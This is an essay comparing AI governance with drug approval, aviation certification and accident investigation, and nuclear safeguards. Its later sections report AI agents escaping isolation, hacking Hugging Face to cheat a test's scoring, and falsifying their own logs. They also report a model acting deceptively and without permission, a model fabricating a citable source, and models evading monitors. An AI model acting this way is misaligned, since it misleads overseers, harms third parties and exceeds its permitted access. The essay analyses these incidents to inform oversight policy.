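The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined an FDA-style system in its 2023 report *Safe before Sale*. Co-author Merlin Stein explained in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* that the report dealt with "foundation models" partly because the frontier keeps moving and is hard to define. A law that covers only the most capable models could require approval for a model in January but no longer cover it by December, even if the model is no safer.

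Even with a clear definition, the regulator would need an endpoint, such as the deaths, heart attacks or cases of liver damage counted in drug trials. Specialists have studied these harms for decades and can estimate how often they occur. For frontier AI, nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of the most serious harms, and nobody may have thought of some of them. Testers often use red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but they tend to look for failures they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, an AI model may also behave better during a test than in use.

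The benefits of an AI system are also hard to measure. Marcus wanted his regulator to balance risks against benefits, as the FDA does. But the AI Now Institute argues that an AI system's effectiveness is harder to judge than a drug's, and that judging it requires knowledge of each field in which people use the system. Regulators can judge a cancer drug by whether it extends patients' lives, but no equivalent result exists for a system that both tutors children and writes software.

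Even with a good endpoint, a trial could miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients). That may be good enough for a drug that treats a serious illness. But if 100 million people use an AI model, a rate just below 1 in 1,000 could mean nearly 100,000 harmful cases, and a single successful biological attack could be catastrophic.

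Models also change after release. A company can retrain a model on new material, and a customer can connect it to tools that let it act on the internet. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone with suitable computers can alter it. Each change may affect the risk, and a regulator would have to decide which ones create a new product. The regulator would also struggle to pool reports of harm from thousands of different versions, whereas doctors reporting a drug's side effect are usually describing the same molecule. One response is to license the companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, but deployers often know less about the model and have less money for testing.

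Some of the danger from AI models arises before release. An unreleased drug that failed its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone, but thieves could copy the weights of an unreleased model and use it. A government worried about theft might therefore want to require approval for large training runs or for the data centres that store the models. This would go well beyond the FDA precedent, because the regulator would control research as well as sales.

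Medicines and AI models also differ in who bears the risk. The main risk from most medicines falls on the patient who hopes to benefit, so a regulator can weigh risks and benefits for the same people. (Infectious diseases and antibiotic resistance are partial exceptions.) A criminal who uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers could harm patients who never agreed to the risk and may never have used the model. This strengthens the case for state control, since neither the seller nor the buyer has enough reason to protect outsiders. But it makes a trial harder to design, because observing users won't reveal most of the harm. It also limits what one country can do, since a dangerous model released abroad could still harm people at home.

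In other respects, the comparison with drugs fits AI better than critics allow. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and data-centre operators may be able to see the large amounts of computing this takes. A regulator could probably find most of these developers, at least until training becomes cheaper. AI companies also depend on a steady supply of new models, as drug companies depend on new drugs, so they would have a similar reason to stay on good terms with a regulator that could block releases.

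Opponents of approval worry most about delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could do more harm than holding back a treatment, because the model might speed up work across the whole economy, including medical research and cyber defence. It adds that large companies can pay lawyers and wait for approval, while start-ups and university laboratories can't. The point about smaller developers is a good objection to any expensive approval process. The harm from delay depends on how long it lasts and how much better the new model is than those already on sale. Patients with no other treatment lose a lot when a drug is late, but people waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the last one.

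### A clinical trial of AI assistance

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a drug trial on whether AI could help a beginner do dangerous biology, one of the risks that most worries governments. Their study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without help from large language models. They registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. They describe it as the largest public trial of its kind.

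The trial was needed because language models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Those tests don't show whether a beginner can get the right advice from a model or carry it out with real equipment. Drug researchers face a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, such as tumour size, which they measure because waiting for survival data would take too long. A surrogate is useful only if it predicts the outcome that matters, and a benchmark score might not predict what a beginner can do in practice.

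The prediction was poor in this case. On the primary endpoint, 5.2% of people with AI help succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about the same size, that is four people compared with five. The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the work.

The result also does not show that AI made no difference. With so few successes, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from about 9 percentage points lower to 6 points higher, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate. The result does count against a very large effect, such as AI enabling a quarter of beginners to succeed, which no written test could have established.

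A regulator would still have trouble using the trial to approve a model. The trial measured results for a group of ordinary beginners, while a government may worry more about one unusually persistent person, or about a trained biologist who needs help with a single step. The models also dated from mid-2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time the results appeared in February 2026. A drug doesn't change while researchers write up the trial. An AI regulator that insisted on this standard of evidence would have to either delay each model for months or approve it based on a trial of its predecessor.

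As a compromise, the institutes could run quick tests on every model and occasional trials to check whether the quick tests predict anything. They could do this without a veto over releases, and it would help them learn which tests a future regulator could trust.

### "Just like an FDA drug"

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the release of AI models to drug approval, a comparison governments had mostly avoided in 2023. Anthropic had disclosed that its model Mythos could quickly find and exploit old flaws in widely used software. Hassett said in a television interview that the administration was considering an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026).

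Taken literally, Hassett's proposal would have put the burden of proof on developers. The order President Trump signed on 2 June instead asked officials to design a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), and Trump had put off signing because he feared the policy would weaken American companies against Chinese rivals.

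Officials would use classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones the process covered. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, pointed to this language to reassure people who feared an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. As before, the drug comparison had helped to make the case for testing before release, but the final policy did not include the power to refuse a release.

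The government soon used another method to keep a model off the market. When Anthropic widened access to Mythos and a related model, Fable, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using them. Anthropic said it could not comply without shutting the models down. Fable returned some weeks later with tighter restrictions on what it would do. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described these events in July 2026 and called the result "a licensing system in disguise".

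Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI, which it thinks would invite political favouritism and help established companies, but it judged the improvised version worse in some ways. Congress limits what the FDA may do, and the agency must tie its decisions to specific risks. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the public never learned what standard Fable had failed or what made it acceptable later. This criticism is fair even if the government was right to be alarmed. Drug approval works partly because the regulator has a veto, but also because companies know roughly what evidence they must produce and can challenge a refusal.

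The American testing center would need to grow considerably to run such a system. By May 2026 it had carried out 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, and had agreements with five leading developers. But it had only about 30 staff, according to a think tank close to the Trump administration that wanted Congress to increase the center's funding. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. An AI regulator would need far fewer staff because it would have far fewer companies to supervise, though it would probably need more than 30.

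### Legal powers in late 2026

Governments elsewhere have given AI oversight some legal force without requiring drug-style approval. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market. This is closer to the American drug law of 1906 than to the modern FDA, because a developer can release a model without the Commission's prior permission and the Commission then needs grounds to intervene.

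Illinois has an AI audit law. Because it requires someone outside a company to check its work, it addresses Sunak's complaint about companies marking their own homework more directly than a voluntary test does. But an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own safety procedures without showing that its model is safe, and an audit doesn't grant permission to sell the model. The White House accord with leading AI companies is weaker still because it is voluntary.

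The European power could still give developers a reason to find problems early, even though they need no approval to launch, if they expect the Commission to act on bad test results. The strength of that incentive will depend on whether the Commission is willing to remove a model that millions of people and businesses already use. Drug regulators rarely face that choice, because they can refuse a doubtful medicine before anyone relies on it.

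## Aviation safety, accident investigation and incident reporting

Ministers rarely cited aviation when they founded the AI safety institutes, although people who want closer oversight of AI often cite large airliners, which are among the safest ways to travel. The UK government did not list aviation among the parallels in its founding paper, and neither Harris nor Raimondo mentioned it at the American launch.

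On 2 November 2023, the day the British institute launched, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on stage. Musk ran the AI company xAI and the rocket company SpaceX. He said that regulation "will be annoying" but that having a referee was a good thing (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*). Reporters picked up the comparison with sport, and The London Economic quoted him as saying, "If you look at any sports game, there's always a referee." A referee enforces rules that both teams already know, but few such rules existed for frontier AI in 2023.

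Among the heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei had come closer to invoking an aviation precedent that July, when he compared AI models to cars and airplanes. Researchers at the British institute took up the safety case, a kind of written argument that aviation and nuclear engineers use, but only after the institute was created.

Anyone who uses aviation as a model for AI safety has to specify which part of it they mean. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs before the aircraft carry passengers, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and NASA collects confidential reports of near misses. An AI body modelled on the FAA would have little in common with one modelled on NASA's reporting office.

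### Certifying a design

Certification is a form of pre-market approval, but it depends much less on trials than drug approval does. For a new airliner, it works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer and the FAA settle which rules apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for features that the rules did not foresee.
2. Engineers list the ways each system could fail and grade each failure by its consequences. The worse the consequences, the rarer the failure must be, and no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
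3. The manufacturer uses calculations, laboratory tests and test flights to show that the design meets the rules.
4. The FAA certifies the design. It separately approves the factory and the individual aircraft.
5. Manufacturers and airlines report faults in service, and the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet.

A catastrophic failure, meaning one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board, must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from past accident rates. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, so regulators allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this allowance equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour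 for each.

No manufacturer could prove such a low rate through test flights. If failures occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). That chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so a tester who has seen no failures by then can be 95% confident that the rate is below λ. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, T is about 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than 800 years to fly that long.

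Engineers get around this by testing the parts and calculating the risk for the whole. Suppose an aircraft has two independent computers, either of which can keep it under control, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. On a one-hour flight, the chance that both fail is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in 10 billion. The manufacturer can check the rate for a single computer with about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a fleet accumulates quickly. But the calculation is only valid if the computers fail independently. If one failure in every thousand disables both at once, perhaps because they share a power supply, the chance of losing both rises to about one in 100 million, ten times the limit.

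Regulators require a disciplined process for writing aircraft software, with stricter reviews and tests for the most critical programs, and engineers must trace the code back to written requirements. Regulators don't ask manufacturers to calculate how often software will fail, because it doesn't wear out like a pump. New aircraft also reuse many parts and methods from older ones that have flown for millions of hours.

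### What frontier AI has instead

AI developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they have no list of requirements to trace that behaviour to. They also can't calculate a model's risk from the known failure rates of its parts. Unlike aircraft makers, they can test thousands of copies at the same time, but this doesn't help with dangers that no tester has imagined, or with a model that behaves better when it is being tested.

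Developers also use several layers of protection, similar to the aircraft's duplicate computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training models inside sealed environments, monitoring them, and cutting the computers off from the internet, so that if one layer fails, the others can limit the harm. These layers are probably much less independent than an aircraft's, because a capable model might search for weaknesses in all of them, whereas a fuel pump doesn't look for ways to disable its backup. OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring works better when a model's written reasoning states its intention to cheat, so a model that hides its intentions could weaken the monitoring while trying to escape.

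Service history is also a poor guide, because new models replace old ones quickly and don't always behave as well. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. The newer model was more deceptive about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without permission, according to company statements quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Millions of safe hours with the first model would not have revealed the problems with the second. OpenAI found them in its own tests, so evaluations can catch some bad designs even without the other evidence that aviation has.

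### Safety cases

Engineers in several industries write safety cases when tests alone can't settle whether something is safe. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that aviation and nuclear power already use them, and recommends that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

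The British institute, AISI, uses "safety case" to mean an organised argument that it is safe to train or use a system in one particular setting. The writer begins with a claim, such as that a model will not enable a serious cyberattack, and divides it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. The writer must also state the assumptions so that a critic can see which ones the conclusion depends on.

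The institute's first template, published in December 2024, was for an inability argument, which holds that a model is too weak to do the harm in question. To make one for hacking, a developer would have to show that:

- the test tasks are no harder than a real attack, so that a model capable of the attack would pass them
- the model fails them
- the testers tried hard enough to bring out its best performance.

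AISI called the template a proof of concept. A full safety case would also have to cover the organisation, for example by arguing that it has a good safety culture and properly trained staff.

Inability arguments stop working once models become capable enough. The institute's researchers expected this, and four more publications had followed by June 2025, according to AISI's *Safety Cases*. One sketched a control argument, in which the developer claims that its precautions would stop a model even if it tried to cause harm. Another sketched an argument that training had left a model with no intention of causing harm. These arguments are much harder to support, since a developer can't observe a model's intentions directly. Developers had also published more than 11 frameworks promising to manage severe risks, and in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton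 and colleagues at the institute suggested that safety cases could help developers carry out those promises.

Specialists in the older industries have been more critical. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety and law researchers at the University of York, want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI and note a lack of peer review.

Aviation also has an example of a safety case that failed to improve safety. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. A later official review found that the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that many of those involved had treated it as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was already safe. An AI company that has already decided to train a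 model could easily make the same mistake.

OpenAI took up the idea of safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, about two months after its own AI agents had attacked another company during a test. The company wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for completing tasks.) OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

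The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the guidelines cover training but not the later use of a model. Starting there would be odd in drug regulation, but it has a parallel in aviation. A prototype aircraft needs an experimental certificate before its first flight, and the FAA restricts where it may fly, because it could crash into people on the ground long before any airline buys one.

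Someone outside the training team would write a dissent looking for holes in the safety case. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and each would have a veto, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article in the Chinese financial press. Thezvi wanted the company's board and technical staff to have vetoes too, and doubted that the full set of measures would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. The vetoes may well stop some dangerous training runs, but everyone who holds one works for the company that wants to train the model.

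### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators also rely on company employees. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises manufacturers' own staff to approve much of the design on its behalf. This makes sense when the manufacturer knows the product best, which is also true of AI companies, but it went badly wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017 with new software that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing's engineers judged that a malfunction would not be catastrophic, because they assumed pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but key FAA staff did not fully understand the change.

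In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, although its own analysis suggested that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing another 157 people. Governments around the world then grounded the aircraft, and US airlines could not fly it again for about 20 months.

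The rule against single faults would have barred the design if Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic. The mistake was an earlier assumption about human behaviour, which the regulator did not challenge firmly enough. AI developers make similar judgements when they decide which dangers to test for and how severe each one is. Even a regulator with a veto can miss such a mistake if it depends on the company to identify the hazards. Most AI developers don't yet face a regulator with that power.

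Defenders of the aviation model can reply that the system eventually corrected itself. Investigators from several countries worked out why the aircraft had crashed, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. That correction depended on accident investigation being separate from certification and carried out by people who had not approved the aircraft.

### Investigating an accident

By international agreement, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft can take part. In the United States, the process goes roughly like this:

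1. The airline must notify the NTSB at once and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders.
2. The NTSB takes charge. It decides what to investigate and can subpoena documents and witnesses.
3. The manufacturer, the airline, the FAA and the unions can supply facts and experts, but NTSB staff write the analysis.
4. The board publishes the probable cause, its recommendations and much of the evidence.
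5. The FAA has to reply to recommendations addressed to it, though it can reject them.

The NTSB's purpose is to prevent the next accident, and American courts can't use its conclusions in claims for damages. It can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. The British AI institute is more like the NTSB than the FAA in this respect, since it examines products and reports what it finds but can't ban anything. The big difference is that the NTSB has a legal right to the evidence, while the institute began with only what companies agreed to provide.

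### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack into software. An agent is an AI model that can take actions on a computer by itself. The company had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

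The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Approval before release would therefore not have prevented the incident.

OpenAI investigated the attack and hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, to examine the agents' behaviour. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the researchers published their own 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

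The outside team was two METR employees and one from Redwood. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the team's terms of work in unusual detail. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six there over three visits, because the company invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

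The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model involved, which the company had made inaccessible. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, even though agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after that date. The team agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, internal investigation or plans to prevent a recurrence, all of which an air accident investigator would expect to cover.

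| | NTSB investigation of an airline crash | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Board proposed by Senator Markey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it begins | Legal duty | OpenAI's invitation | Legal mandate for major cyber incidents |
| Access to evidence | Subpoena | What OpenAI agreed to share | Subpoena |
| Scope | NTSB decides | Agreed with OpenAI, which set the dates | Technical, organisational and systemic causes |
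| Published report | NTSB controls the text | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Public findings and recommendations required |

METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so. It also acknowledged worrying that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, a pressure the NTSB doesn't face. This worry affected some of the team's drafting and redaction decisions. METR stood by its findings and called the exercise an excellent precedent. On the forum LessWrong, where the report was copied as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a commenter called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence".

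Both reactions are reasonable. OpenAI gave outsiders far more information than the public would otherwise have had, and their report contains plenty that embarrasses the company. But OpenAI could also have refused to let them in or stopped after the first two days, as a company with more to hide probably would have.

The evidence was less reliable than a flight recorder. Many of the agents tried to alter the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed the test's scoring system would read them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated, though all the ones it saw were obvious experiments. The records were so long that the team relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but could not rule this out.

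Part of this problem looks fixable. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing agents' records in a form that nobody can alter, and these records would serve the same purpose as flight recorders in aviation. Finding people or trustworthy software to read millions of pages of them will be harder.

In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Its five members would have subpoena powers but no regulatory powers, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The president would appoint them with Senate confirmation. Critics of the current arrangement think AI companies have too much control over investigations of their own failures, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

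In 2022 the Biden administration set up a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the NTSB, to study major hacks. It had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for technology and security companies. The Trump administration dismissed the members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese operation against American telephone networks. Markey's bill would give its board subpoena power, and a board created by law would be harder to abolish.

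An NTSB for AI would still have fewer advantages than the original. A plane crash is hard to hide, but an AI company may be the only one to know that its agents misbehaved. The NTSB can also send its recommendations to the FAA, which can make them compulsory. Without an equivalent AI regulator, companies would follow a board's recommendations only voluntarily.

### Reporting near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn those at other airlines.

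The FAA tried to collect reports of safety incidents itself, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the job. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a confidential report. Analysts there read it, call the sender if they need more details, and then remove anything that would identify the sender. They send out warnings about urgent hazards and add reports to a public database. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

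The British founding paper came close to this idea without mentioning aviation. In it, the UK government suggested a channel for the public to report harms and a process for companies to disclose information to bodies responsible for public safety. The government saw parallels in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety but did not explain them. Each field has its own reporting practices. In cybersecurity, researchers often report a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before criminals find out. Nuclear operators share lessons from minor faults with operators in other countries, and food companies have to tell the authorities when they discover they have sold something unsafe.

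Ministers also thought the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" between companies, which may hesitate to share information directly because of competition law and trade secrets. This resembles NASA's role. The institute's lack of regulatory power could be an advantage here, because staff at an AI company might tell it things they would hide from a regulator that could punish them.

AI companies have so far reported incidents slowly and voluntarily. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents in which its models had behaved in unintended ways, along with six previously unreported cases. In one case, from October 2025, a model could not find the public information it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it as a source. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reported that Anthropic, Meta and the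 Chinese company Moonshot AI had also disclosed incidents months late. OpenAI's employees report cases to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. The company acknowledged that the industry has no common standard for what to disclose.

A standard would have to define a near miss. Thezvi wanted OpenAI to record an incident whenever a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Aviation's experience supports this, since the United crew's mistake was worth reporting even though nobody was hurt. Recording these incidents would produce many more reports, but an attempt that fails this month might succeed with the next model.

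Congress is considering both mandatory and voluntary reporting. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents and submit to independent reviews, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A top OpenAI executive has endorsed the independent reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Markey's bill would add a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses in cybersecurity, which is closer to NASA's aviation reporting system than the FRONTIER Act is.

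Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI. Hundreds of thousands of people fly, direct or repair aircraft in the United States, so NASA can describe a mistake without revealing who made it. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a detailed account of an incident might identify the company, or even the team, to anyone in the field. NASA's system also gives people a reason to come forward, because the FAA can agree to waive penalties. Neither the British institute nor any other British body with rules written for frontier AI had penalties to waive.

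## The nuclear agency and international inspection

A drug or aviation regulator has little power over what companies build in other countries. On 22 May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for a body with international reach. They wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI systems far more capable than people. The International Atomic Energy Agency, based in Vienna, checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Within two weeks, newspapers reported that Downing Street was considering an AI version in London, but the government announced a summit instead.

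### What Downing Street considered

OpenAI's proposed agency would have had authority over any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system. OpenAI thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this oversight workable. Companies could begin by adopting some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them. Models below the threshold would need no licence or audit. This exemption suited OpenAI commercially, because its leaders judged the systems then on sale to be about as risky as other internet technologies.

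Altman repeated the comparison on a world tour in June, according to the Singapore research institute RSIS (2023). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also backed the idea of an agency like the IAEA.

The British reports came from unnamed sources. PTI's *UK PM Rishi Sunak planning global AI watchdog* (2023) relayed a 3 June story from The Times that Downing Street was considering, among other ideas, a global authority in London modelled on the IAEA. The plans were at an early stage. A minister told The Times that Britain was the best place for such a body because many leading AI companies already had a strong presence there. Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator*, drawing on the Financial Times, linked the plans to both the IAEA and the physics laboratory CERN, and added that Sunak had discussed global regulation with Altman the week before.

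Accounts differ on how serious the idea of an IAEA-like watchdog was. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* presented it as one of three things Sunak would propose in Washington, but government sources told the Guardian that a new international organisation was unrealistic.

The Wilson Center's version is the weakest evidence, because it describes what Sunak was going to say and gives no source. The Times and Guardian stories can both be true, since a prime minister's office often discusses ideas that some officials consider hopeless, and an early plan can be dropped within days. Somebody in Downing Street probably took the IAEA model seriously for a short time. OpenAI's proposal and Sunak's meeting with Altman may have prompted this interest, though the order of events doesn't prove it.

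At a joint news conference with President Biden on 8 June, Sunak said they had agreed to work together on AI safety, "including multilaterally", and that Britain would host the first global summit on it. Biden (2023) said in *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* that the United States was looking to Britain to lead a group of nations in working out a proposal that autumn. Neither man mentioned the IAEA or a new agency. When a reporter asked how regulating AI would go any better than the world's efforts on climate change, Sunak pointed to the UN climate conferences, where governments negotiate cuts in emissions and share research. The precedent he chose in public that day was a meeting of governments, like the summit he later organised.

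Sunak had not quite given up on a larger role for Britain. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) previewed his 12 June speech and described him as presenting the country as a possible home for a global regulator. Blair and Hague's report, published the next day, proposed an international laboratory called Sentinel that could act as a regulator's "brain". By late October expectations were lower. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* predicted that neither the summit nor the new AI Safety Institute would deliver an international regulatory framework, though both could be important first steps.

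### How nuclear safeguards work

Nuclear safeguards are the IAEA's system for verifying that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For a country without nuclear weapons, the system works roughly as follows:

1. The government declares all its nuclear material and where it is. It also gives the agency the design of each facility and, for a new one, does so before any material arrives.
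2. Inspectors visit and compare the operator's records with the government's reports. They count fuel assemblies and containers, and weigh and sample the material.
3. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and seals. A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a container, but it shows that someone has. Some seals record each opening electronically.
4. Inspectors wipe surfaces with very clean cloth. Laboratories can analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which may reveal work that the government never declared.
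5. When the figures don't match, inspectors measure again and ask for an explanation. If they don't get a good one, the agency's head can take the matter to its board, on which 35 governments sit. The board can find the country in breach and report it to the UN Security Council.

The IAEA can't fine a country or shut down a reactor, and the Security Council can impose sanctions only if none of its five permanent members vetoes them. OpenAI's leaders proposed an agency that could restrict the deployment of an AI system on its own authority, which is a good deal more power than the IAEA has.

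*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), written for the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, credits the agency with discovering several violations and, except in North Korea, helping to reverse them. It counted Iran as a success "thus far". Inspectors do not control how governments respond to their findings. In June 2025, the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

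### When the error is bigger than a bomb

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, including an allowance for losses during manufacture. Inspectors also have to be quick, since the agency estimates that a country with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. Starting from used reactor fuel, it would take one to three months.

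Counting is easy when the material sits in sealed fuel assemblies. It is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel and extracts the plutonium, because inspectors have to measure liquids and powders. They work out a balance for each period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, takes in 7,500 and ships out 7,450. It should have 150 kilograms left, but inspectors find 130. The missing 20 kilograms is two and a half significant quantities. But if the standard error of the year's measurements is 1% of what the plant took in, or 75 kilograms, an honest operator could easily show a gap of 20.

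With a standard error of 75 kilograms, inspectors who want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm should react only to a gap above 1.645 standard errors, or about 123 kilograms. A theft must be another 1.645 standard errors larger to have a 95% chance of pushing the gap past that line. The smallest loss inspectors can reliably detect is therefore about 247 kilograms (3.29 × 75), more than 30 significant quantities.

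These numbers are realistic for Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated a limit of 246 kilograms for it in 1990, according to Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* With a balance every month, the plant in the example would take in 625 kilograms per period, and the limit would fall to about 21 kilograms. That is still more than two significant quantities, and a patient thief could take slightly less than that each month, so the agency also uses cameras and seals.

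Real plants have had gaps of this size. In January 2003 Japanese government scientists said that a reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kilograms less plutonium since 1977 than it should have. The science ministry later blamed a calculation error, reduced the discrepancy to 59 kilograms and ruled out theft, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The remaining gap was more than seven significant quantities. Lyman, a scientist at an American group critical of the plutonium industry, doubted that officials could account for the rest as precisely as they claimed. They attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, which is hard to measure.

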